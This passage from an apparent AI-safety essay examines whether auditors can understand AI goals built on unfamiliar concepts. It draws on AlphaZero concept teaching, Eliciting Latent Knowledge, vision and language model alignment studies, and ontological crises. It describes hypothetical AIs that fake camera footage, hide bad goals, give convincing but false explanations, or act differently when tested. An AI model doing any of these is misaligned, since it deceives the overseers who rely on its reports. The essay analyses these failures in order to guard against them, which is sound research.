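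Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, accept that existing words may be enough to describe any machine concept, but object that the description could be long and awkward to use. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what they meant every time, and they couldn't easily form words like "houseboat". A new word for the hospital AI's concept would likewise save work when auditors met the concept again in another system, but somebody would still have to work out the 50 conditions the first time.

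### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Some alien concepts are superhuman, meaning that people lack them because the concepts depend on knowledge or predictive skill beyond human level. The best evidence that people can learn such concepts comes from AlphaZero, a program that became far better than any human at chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through the moves that could follow.

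Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for its concepts without deciding in advance what they might be. For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity, v, that favoured the preferred line at every step:

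v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t,

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the network's activity t steps into the better and the worse line. Many directions can satisfy this, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most entries zero. If AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They also concentrated on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, since these were more likely to involve ideas it had learned late in training.

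Most of the candidate concepts were useless for teaching. Some were probably familiar ideas, and others applied to only one position. To filter them, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. Fewer than 18 in 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

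Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn some of the surviving concepts without being told what the concepts were. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
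| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoking a pawn move that drove it away, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened the opposing king, though the detour looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, AlphaZero could come out ahead by giving up its queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible exchange. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the four after studying it.

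Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It had only four players, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. When the researchers trained the weaker version of AlphaZero, they compared the results with training on random positions from its games, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters.

Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they only learned to find some of the moves. An auditor would also need to know what a concept does and doesn't cover. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what the queen sacrifice has in common with another puzzle for the same concept. Agreeing with AlphaZero 47 per cent of the time is impressive in such difficult positions, but it would be a poor basis for approving a goal.

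The researchers could also choose concepts that were easy to teach, whereas an auditor has to work with whichever concept the goal refers to. And the researchers needed some of the best chess players in the world as students. If only a handful of experts can learn a concept, everyone else has to trust them about whether a goal that refers to it is acceptable.

### Coining words for machine concepts

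Existing vocabulary may poorly describe what happens inside a strong chess program. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones.

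Hewitt and colleagues propose giving machine concepts new names, partly so that researchers remember to check what each concept covers. If researchers call something in a network "sentiment", they may assume it covers what people mean by sentiment.

The method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the list of numbers that represents this word, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. In one test, a new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length. The model, Gemma, never met the length requirement with the ordinary word but often did with the new one. In another test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It usually chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20 per cent chance of matching a randomly chosen number. A new word for "diverse" greatly improved its chances.

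Those two tests taught the model something that people wanted. A third tried to teach people something about the model, which is what an audit needs. Gemma wrote several answers to each request and scored them, and training then gave a new word the meaning "the kind of answer Gemma scores highly". Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely good in this sense, but refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was extremely "not good". The refusal was informative because refusals were often the answers that Gemma scored lowest. But the average scores for the two kinds of answer were close, 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

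People can have a word for a concept without understanding it, as Hewitt and colleagues recognise. They can try to learn more by asking the model what the word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a new word to make a model give incorrect answers, then asked the model questions such as what responses of this kind are like. A summary of its replies correctly identified the behaviour, although some questions produced nothing useful for some words. The researchers could check the summary because they already knew what the word was supposed to do. If people lacked the concept, they would have to test the summary by using it to predict what the model would do next.

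### Learning from an AI's mathematics

Mathematicians have had more success than the grandmasters at putting an AI's ideas into their own terms. In 2026, Claude found a faster way to solve two standard problems in computer science. One of them, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes a number of steps proportional to n², and many researchers had assumed that nobody could reduce the exponent. Claude was supposed to be checking and improving some cryptographic constructions, but instead it found the new algorithm in a 16-million-token session with no human input.

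Alman and Vassilevska Williams received the algorithm in September and published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026) in October, having simplified, strengthened and extended the result. Their version solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps. It adapts a 1982 method for multiplying matrices to skip calculations whose results aren't needed. They report that they had tried something similar with other mathematical identities and failed, so Claude's idea was new to them, though they already knew most of its ingredients. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed later in October.

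This is encouraging for goals that experts can build out of familiar parts. But the mathematicians also had help that an auditor of goals lacks. Once the paper was finished, Claude verified the main results in Lean, a system that checks every step of a proof by computer, so people could trust the results without following the argument.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a more extreme case. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In August 2026, Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of it in about eleven days. They built on existing libraries and followed the argument Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor published in the 1990s. The Lean proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. Reading it at a line a second would take 150 days without a break. People occasionally commented on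 priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Two independent checking programs accepted the proof.

It wouldn't matter if some of those 13 million lines used concepts that no person had. The checker confirms that each step follows, so a person only has to read the final statement and decide whether it is what they meant.

No program can check whether a goal is good the way Lean can check whether a proof is valid. A program could check a plan against a formal definition of a good outcome for patients, but someone would have to write that definition, and the program couldn't check whether it was the right one. Similarly, Lean will accept a valid proof even if the theorem isn't the one people meant to prove. When a goal refers to an alien concept, people can't read the statement of the goal itself.

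### When nobody can learn the concept

Whether people can learn a concept depends partly on how much time they have. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a modern physicist trying to explain electronics to people in the year 500. Some might understand after a few decades of teaching, but that wouldn't help anyone who had to decide within a week whether a device was safe.

Other concepts might be too big. Suppose one depended on 100,000 conditions, none of which mattered much individually. At ten words each, the description would be a million words long. Someone could read it in about 70 hours, but they couldn't keep it in mind well enough to judge a new case.

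If people can't understand how an AI represents a situation, perhaps they can train it to answer questions about the situation in their own terms. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, has worked on this approach. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the difficulty with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. The AI that controls the vault's machinery predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences could interfere with the camera so that it shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense know that the diamond is gone.

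The researchers want to add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that uses the AI's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They describe two reporters that training might produce. A direct translator converts the AI's information about the world into human terms. For example, if the AI keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

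| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | A diamond | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first two kinds of case, and the reporters give identical answers on those, so training gives no basis for choosing between them. Mistakes in the labels can make training favour the wrong reporter. If 100 of 10,000 training examples contain a fake that fooled the labellers, the human simulator matches every label and the direct translator matches only 99 per cent.

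### Would better training data help?

Christiano and colleagues consider several improvements, such as having a person plan the tampering and then label the result. This person knows what happened, so a reporter that copies an ordinary viewer will get some answers wrong. But a reporter could still succeed by reasoning as the best-informed human viewer would, checking for every trick a person might think of. It would fail only when the AI used a trick that no person understood, such as an obscure physical effect in the camera's transistors.

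Another proposal is for AI assistants to teach people about such effects. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if the assistants are honest and competent, training a network to make good predictions might take much less computing than training one that can also explain them. Their example is a future program that predicts how proteins fold, as opposed to one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes this as a gap between the understanding that gradient descent can build and the understanding that people could reach through scientific inquiry with similar resources.

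The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal based on pairs of situations with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in only one of them. A human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. That would rule out the simplest simulator, but a reporter could also pass by responding to another difference between the situations, such as whether the machinery had moved.

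In the worst case, the best way to predict the video might not involve anything like the concepts "diamond" and "thief". People would then have to find the diamond and the thief in an unfamiliar description of the world. Christiano and colleagues hoped that the right translation might be obvious once someone found it, but they wanted a procedure that would identify it for any predictor, and they didn't have one.

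These arguments show that training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually will. How likely that is probably depends on whether the AI shares our concepts. If the AI has a concept of a diamond much like ours, direct translation requires little more than looking it up. If it doesn't, the translation may be long and complicated, whereas simulating a human viewer requires only a good model of people, which a capable AI is likely to have anyway. Training that favours simple solutions would therefore be most likely to produce an honest reporter when the AI's concepts are close to ours, which is also when people need one least.

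Some methods may avoid relying on human labels. The post *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero* mentions an argument by the researcher Collin Burns that methods of finding concepts without labels should still work on superhuman systems. These methods would have no human mistakes to copy, but someone would still have to identify the concepts they found. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* has the narrower aim of distinguishing predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay. An alarm for the second kind of prediction could be useful even if nobody understood the trick that triggered it.

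### Using other AI systems as translators

A second AI that understood an unfamiliar concept could act as a translator and do much of the work of checking a goal that refers to it. For each test case, an auditor has to know whether the case falls under the AI's concept and whether people would want that outcome. The translator could answer the first question, leave the second to people, and choose which cases to show them. Random checks of the hospital AI's concept of consent took 500 hours, but if a translator could pick out the 300 most doubtful cases, people could review them in five hours.

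People would then be relying on the translator to interpret the concept correctly, which may require a system about as capable as the one being examined. They would also be relying on it to identify which differences people care about. A summary that leaves out 2 of 50 conditions might be accurate for nearly every patient and still omit a condition that mattered.

The translator also has to be honest. If training rewards explanations that people find convincing, the translator may learn to describe the goal they hoped for, which is the human simulator problem again. Asking the original system to explain itself is even riskier, because a system with a bad goal has a reason to hide it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* calls such explanations an extra point of failure.

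People can test a translator without understanding the concept. They could read the translator's explanation, predict which of two outcomes the system will choose in new cases, and see how often they are right. This is similar to what the grandmasters did, and it would expose a made-up explanation. But it works only when people can observe the choice, and a system that knows it is being tested could choose differently.

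A second translator helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and two copies of the same model may well miss the same bad goals. Other proposals would reduce the trust required by dividing a difficult question into parts small enough for a person to check. In debate, for example, one AI can point to the weakest step in another's explanation, so that the judge needs to examine only that step. This could save a lot of work with a concept made of 50 conditions. It's less clear that debate would help with a concept made of 100,000 tiny influences, because checking any one of them wouldn't show whether the whole explanation was right.

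### Judging results, or refusing the goal

People could also judge a goal by what it leads to instead of trying to understand it. They often do this with human experts, and the owner of the vault does it too, by looking at the predicted video instead of studying the machinery. Many alien concepts refer to things that eventually have effects people understand. Someone in the year 500 couldn't have learned what radiation was, but they would have understood that people who handled a certain rock became ill.

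But they might have found out only years later, and someone choosing between goals needs to know the consequences in advance. That person has to rely on predictions, which in practice may come from the same AI. The AI will also tend to select plans whose predicted results look good, including any that look better than they are. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they don't want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than an AI can find ways to fool them.

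Results also show only what a goal does in the situations people examine. A system could produce good results in thousands of hospitals and behave very differently in an epidemic. Judging the goal by its results therefore runs into the same problem of rare cases that made consent so much work to check, and the auditor no longer has a concept to suggest where to look.

Refusing any goal that nobody can explain takes much less work than figuring out what its concept is, because the auditor only has to establish that the concept isn't one people intended. But developers would have to retrain or abandon systems that might have been safe, and some may be unwilling to. Christiano and colleagues worry that systems whose plans nobody can follow will be very effective, in which case somebody is likely to use them despite the risk.

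Developers could make this checking easier by refusing alien goals while still allowing alien plans. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem worked much like this. People supplied one line they understood, and Claude could reach it by any valid route. For the vault, people would specify that the diamond must stay in the room, and the AI could use any physics to keep it there. Lean could confirm that the proof established the theorem, but to confirm that a plan would keep the diamond in the room, people would need something like the direct translator, which nobody yet knows how to train reliably.

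## Does greater capability bring AI concepts closer to human ones?

On most measures researchers have tried, AI systems become more like people as they improve, but only up to a point. The similarity then levels off or falls, often before the system matches human ability. Some of this change seems to reflect better memory or fewer mistakes rather than alien concepts. A system whose concepts match people's today may also revise them later, so an auditor may have to check its goal more than once.

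### Two predictions

In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Hubinger reported a prediction by Olah about how easy networks are to interpret as they become more capable. It has four stages:

1. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read, because each coefficient shows how much one input counts.
2. Somewhat stronger models are hard to read. They don't have the capacity to represent the right concepts, so they rely on confused ones that only roughly track the real thing.
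3. Models near human level have clear concepts that people recognise.
4. Models beyond human level have concepts that are still clear but increasingly alien.

Olah supported the improvement between the second and third stages by noting that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. Hubinger suspected that the decline at the end came from assuming people would interpret the models without help. If other AI systems helped, interpretability might level off or keep improving.

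The Platonic representation hypothesis suggests that models of the same world should keep converging as they improve. But this would bring AI concepts closer to ours only where ours are already close to the best ones, which is plausible for trees and chairs but much less so for proteins. Where ours are further from the best ones, AI systems' concepts could become more similar to each other while moving away from ours.

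### Is there a confused stage?

Commenting on *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Olah later said that he had drawn the curve for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. He still thought that image networks sometimes get harder to understand and then easier. A network that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand if its inputs connect directly to its outputs, but very hard once there is a layer in between. AlexNet is noticeably easier to understand than the digit network with the added layer, and InceptionV1 is easier still.

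Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that language models follow this pattern. Tiny image networks are hard to interpret, but single-layer language models turned out to be easier to interpret than large ones. This could still fit the curve if single-layer models belong to the first stage and the large models of the time were still in the second. But this explanation makes the curve hard to test, since nobody has an independent way to tell which stage a model is in.

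Olah also suggested that a network might be hard to read because it has memorised peculiarities of its training data, or because it stores several features in the same neurons, which researchers call superposition. He suspected that superposition was the main cause in language models. The cause matters to an auditor because a better tool could separate a clear concept from others that share its neurons, but no tool will find a clear concept if the network's own concept is confused. For example, a small model might treat "cheese" and the French "fromage" as two loosely related words, while a larger one has a single concept for both.

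### Are larger vision models easier to read?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people could interpret individual units in nine image networks. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and images that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They were right about 80 per cent of the time, with little difference between networks. Across more than 130,000 answers, no newer network did better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Any improvement in interpretability up to GoogLeNet therefore did not continue in the newer networks tested.

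However, participants could beat chance on this test without useful examples. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated it for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with images that revealed almost nothing about the unit. Guessing would have given a score of 50 per cent, but participants scored 60 per cent on one network and 54 per cent on the other, presumably by ruling out the wrong answer. The original scores were 83 and 80 per cent, so the network that had seemed easier to interpret exceeded its baseline by less, 23 points compared with 26.

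Colin and colleagues then tested six vision transformers with a task that was harder to solve by elimination. They extracted features with sparse autoencoders and asked people to click on the part of a new image where a feature would be active. Chance was 50 points. A network trained on human labels scored 86, while four more broadly trained networks of the same size scored between 71 and 80. A network's performance on other tasks didn't predict its score. Its agreement with people about broad categories did, but a correlation across only six networks is weak evidence.

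When people described features in words, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, the network with the lowest score on the clicking task. This should worry auditors, because feeling confident that one understands a feature is poor evidence of understanding it.

Developers can also train for readability directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models with a built-in concept module, meant to keep their representations understandable to people. All four of its interpretability measures improved as the models used more computing, across a thousandfold range, and the module only slightly changed how fast performance improved. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't make a model unreadable, but it doesn't cover models trained in the usual way or abilities beyond human level.

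### Human-like vision peaks early

A network can be easy to interpret without representing things as people do, so researchers also compare networks with brains and behaviour. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) examined how well networks predict the responses of neurons in a part of the monkey brain that helps to recognise objects. The fit improved until networks reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. At that level, the best networks explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks fitted worse. People probably score above 70 per cent, so the decline began earlier than it does on Olah's curve.

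A comparison with other recordings included 111 networks that were as accurate as people and 4 that were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, fitted the monkey data no better than MobileNetV3, a network from 2019. All four belong to the same family, so they are a small sample of networks with superhuman vision.

Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of photographs that helped them recognise an object. As networks became more accurate, the similarity between the parts they relied on and the parts people marked rose and then fell. Some of the most accurate networks used backgrounds and even watermarks. This strategy differs from ours, but the concept of a watermark is hardly alien to us, since anyone can understand it once someone points one out.

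Training networks to use the parts people marked made them more human-like again, including in their fit to the monkey brain, so the decline isn't inevitable. But people can mark the important parts only when they can do the task themselves, which limits this remedy for superhuman systems.

Other researchers found that the match with brains levels off without falling. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions. With training computation C measured in units of 10^13 operations, they found

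match with brain recordings ≈ 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

match with behaviour ≈ 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06),

where 1 is a perfect score. On these formulas, no amount of computing takes the match with brains above 0.48. The match with behaviour, meaning which objects networks and primates confuse with each other, keeps improving towards 1. But halving the remaining gap takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much computing, and Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the formulas may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

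A follow-up, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), covered eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people, and the match levelled off in all of them. Adding brain data to one network's training raised its average match only from 0.529 to 0.535 and lowered its accuracy from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent.

The two groups may disagree about the decline because they compared different sets of networks. Linsley and colleagues used existing networks that differ in many ways besides accuracy, and drew their trend through the best-fitting ones. Gokce and Schrimpf trained most of their own and systematically varied size and data. The decline may therefore be due more to how the most accurate networks were built than to accuracy itself. Neither group found that networks become steadily more brain-like all the way to human level.

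### Language models that predict too well

Studies of reading give the clearest example of models becoming more like people as they approach human ability, then less like them as they pass it. People read a word faster when they can predict it, so researchers test how well a language model's word probabilities explain reading times. For years, models that predicted the next word better also explained reading times better. From about 2022, the relationship reversed. Oh and Linzen (2025) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that this happened because the models had become much better than people at predicting words.

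Two proposed causes of the mismatch between language models and human readers involve memory. The first is that models remember more facts from training. A twelve-year-old has met at most 100 million words, while developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion tokens, roughly 150,000 times as many. A model is therefore likely to know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, which many readers don't know. The second is that a model can recall a word from thousands of words earlier. Models fit human reading better if researchers give them less training data or make them attend more to recent words.

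Oh and Linzen explain this superhuman skill without appealing to any superhuman concepts. A reader who has never heard of Tupelo still understands what a birthplace is. An auditor could therefore share all of a model's concepts and still be worse than the model at predicting the next word.

The evidence from brain recordings is mixed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study of models at 34 points during training on 300 billion tokens. Their match with the brain's language areas peaked after 2 to 8 billion tokens, then levelled off or declined. It followed their grasp of grammar more closely than their ability to use language to get things done. But the review by López-Cardona and colleagues includes work in which the match kept rising by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in model size. The early peak can't be a sign of concepts beyond ours,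 because it came long before the models were superhuman at anything much.

### Training beyond human examples

Training on human text rewards a model for predicting what people would write. Later training often rewards it for being right or useful, which could lead it away from human ways of thinking. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using records of 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. They measured how well models predicted each person's choices, before and after this later training.

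Base models, which have only been pretrained, got better at predicting people with each generation. Further training made them worse in almost every comparison, and the gap between the base models and their further-trained versions grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The gap averaged 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.11 for those trained to follow instructions. These effects are small, and were largest in experiments on language and reasoning.

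Much of this may be due to human mistakes. People get certain probability puzzles wrong, so a model that has learned to solve them will predict people's answers less well. The model may still have the same concept of probability as a person who gets the puzzle right. The loss is also avoidable, since Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in some of these experiments, became better at predicting people's choices in new ones too.

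None of this tests Olah's fourth stage directly. The best evidence for it is still AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games and used concepts that were new to world champions. But those players seem to have learned some of them, and mathematicians could restate Claude's algorithm for 3SUM in their own terms. Concepts beyond ours seem to exist, but experts can partly learn most of the examples so far.

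### Do abler minds prefer simpler goals?

Greater capability could also change which goals a system is likely to have. According to one argument, intelligence is largely a matter of finding patterns, which let a mind describe many facts briefly. If training pushes a system to compress its concepts, it may also compress the system's goals, making those that are simplest in the system's own terms more likely.

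The simplest goals may be ones that a system can assess piece by piece and that have no awkward limits. "Make as many copies of a certain molecule as possible" may be simpler than "Fill this room with copies of the molecule" because it doesn't depend on what counts as a room. Almost nobody would want a powerful system to have the simpler goal. A schemer could drift towards it without anyone noticing, because it would behave well in training whatever its final goal was.

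Compressed knowledge can be slow to use, though. Someone who knew only the basic laws of physics would take far too long to work out whether the ice in a drink was about to melt. And a park ranger who learns evolutionary theory doesn't forget the facts about animals that it explains. The argument therefore works better as a weaker claim, that more capable minds organise what they know under fewer principles. They might organise their goals this way too, since a mind with many unrelated goals has to keep resolving conflicts between them.

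Critics reply that compressing a goal should not change it. Suppose a simple AI has to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of numbers from 1 to 10, so it takes 10 bits to specify the right one. A cleverer AI with 16 concepts for such sets, including "even", needs only 4 bits, so its goal pointer is shorter but still refers to the same five numbers.

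This works only if the new ontology has a close equivalent for the old concept. Someone who hopes to reach the edge of the Earth, and then learns that the Earth is round, has to settle for something else, such as a pole or outer space. "Air" is a less extreme example. A mind that once thought of air as a basic substance would learn that it is about 78 per cent nitrogen, 21 per cent oxygen and 1 per cent argon, and that many other mixtures are borderline cases of air. It might find it simpler to care about "gas" instead. If its goal was to keep a room full of air, it would then accept any gas, including ones that would kill the people inside.

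Another reply is that more capable minds gain new concepts as well as compress old ones. A dog seems to have more complicated goals than a single-celled organism, and a mathematician may want to prove a theorem that most people couldn't understand. Each concept may take up less space, but there are more of them, so goals of every length become possible and there is no particular reason to expect the simplest ones.

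The replies seem strong enough to show that compression alone doesn't lead to worthless goals. They are less reassuring for an auditor, because a goal that refers to a newly gained concept could take a great deal of work to understand, whereas a goal about copies of a molecule would at least be easy to recognise and reject. These arguments all rest on thought experiments, since nobody has yet measured whether goals get simpler as systems improve.

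### When a system revises its ontology

The examples of air and the edge of the Earth raise a problem even for a system whose goal has passed an audit. Its goal refers to a concept in its world model, and the world model may change. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this problem an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, so it can no longer use its old definition to work out what to aim for.

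His solution is to translate each state in the new model into a mixture of states in the old one. If φ(t | s) is the share of old state t in new state s, the value of the new state is

U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

To find φ, he looks for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible, both about the effects of actions and what the agent will see.

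In his worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers the corridor has five squares. The best translation matches the end squares and the squares next to them to their old equivalents, and splits the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The agent's goal stays the same, because the right end still has a value of 1 and every other square 0.

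Suppose the goal had been to stand on the second square from the left. The same translation gives that square a value of 1 and the new middle square a value of about 0.5. An auditor who had approved the goal would have to decide whether standing on the middle square should count as meeting it.

De Blanc's program also found different translations depending on where its search started, and he kept the best of ten runs. He calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. A real system might not translate its goal at all. Its pointer could keep leading to the same internal variable while further training changed what that variable stood for.

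One way around the problem is to define the goal by what the agent's sensors report, since the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the agent may then manipulate the signal, as the AI in the diamond vault could fake the camera's picture.

Language models already show a small change of this kind within a single task. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a reasoning model, QwQ, on block-stacking puzzles that used unfamiliar names for the usual terms. Over a long chain of reasoning, its representations under different names became more alike, and the model it was built from behaved similarly on the same text. The change involved the meanings of unfamiliar words rather than the model's goal, but a concept that an auditor reads at the start of a long task may still have changed slightly by the end.

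### Which concepts survive a revision?

Both models have to account for the ends of the corridor because the agent can see them, so the ends carry over to the new model. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem shows that a natural latent of the old model also carries over if the new model predicts the same observations and can explain what those observations have in common.

Temperature meets this condition in everyday circumstances. Thermometers at opposite ends of a tank of gas agree, and quantum physics predicts their readings as well as classical physics did. Whatever a quantum model uses to explain why the thermometers agree must therefore determine the temperature, even if the model contains nothing like classical particles. This argument doesn't cover a goal about the exact path of one atom, because the rest of the gas contains almost no information about that path.

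The condition can fail when the old model made wrong predictions, which is often why the system revised that model. Even when the condition holds, the goal pointer may now refer to something else, so the auditor still has to check what it refers to.

### Paying for the audit again

The random check of the hospital AI's concept of consent took 500 hours. If the AI's world model changes every month and the auditor starts again each time, the checks take 6,000 hours a year, which is more than three people's full-time work. If a five-hour screening of each change can show whether it affects the concept, and only two changes a year do, the total falls to 1,060 hours. A reliable way to detect that a concept has changed could therefore be more useful than a faster way to read it.

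Each check is also another chance to miss something. Suppose each monthly revision has a 1 per cent chance of turning an acceptable goal into a bad one, and an audit catches 58 per cent of bad goals, as the best agents did in AuditBench. Over five years, the chance that at least one bad change gets past its first audit is about 22 per cent. Later audits might catch it, but by then the system could have been pursuing the wrong goal for months.

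An auditor can save work by keeping old test cases and rerunning them after each revision to see whether any verdicts change. But old cases can't test a distinction the system has only just learned to make. If the hospital AI learns to recognise early dementia from the way patients speak, it may start to treat some signatures differently, and none of the old cases will include a recording of the patient's voice.
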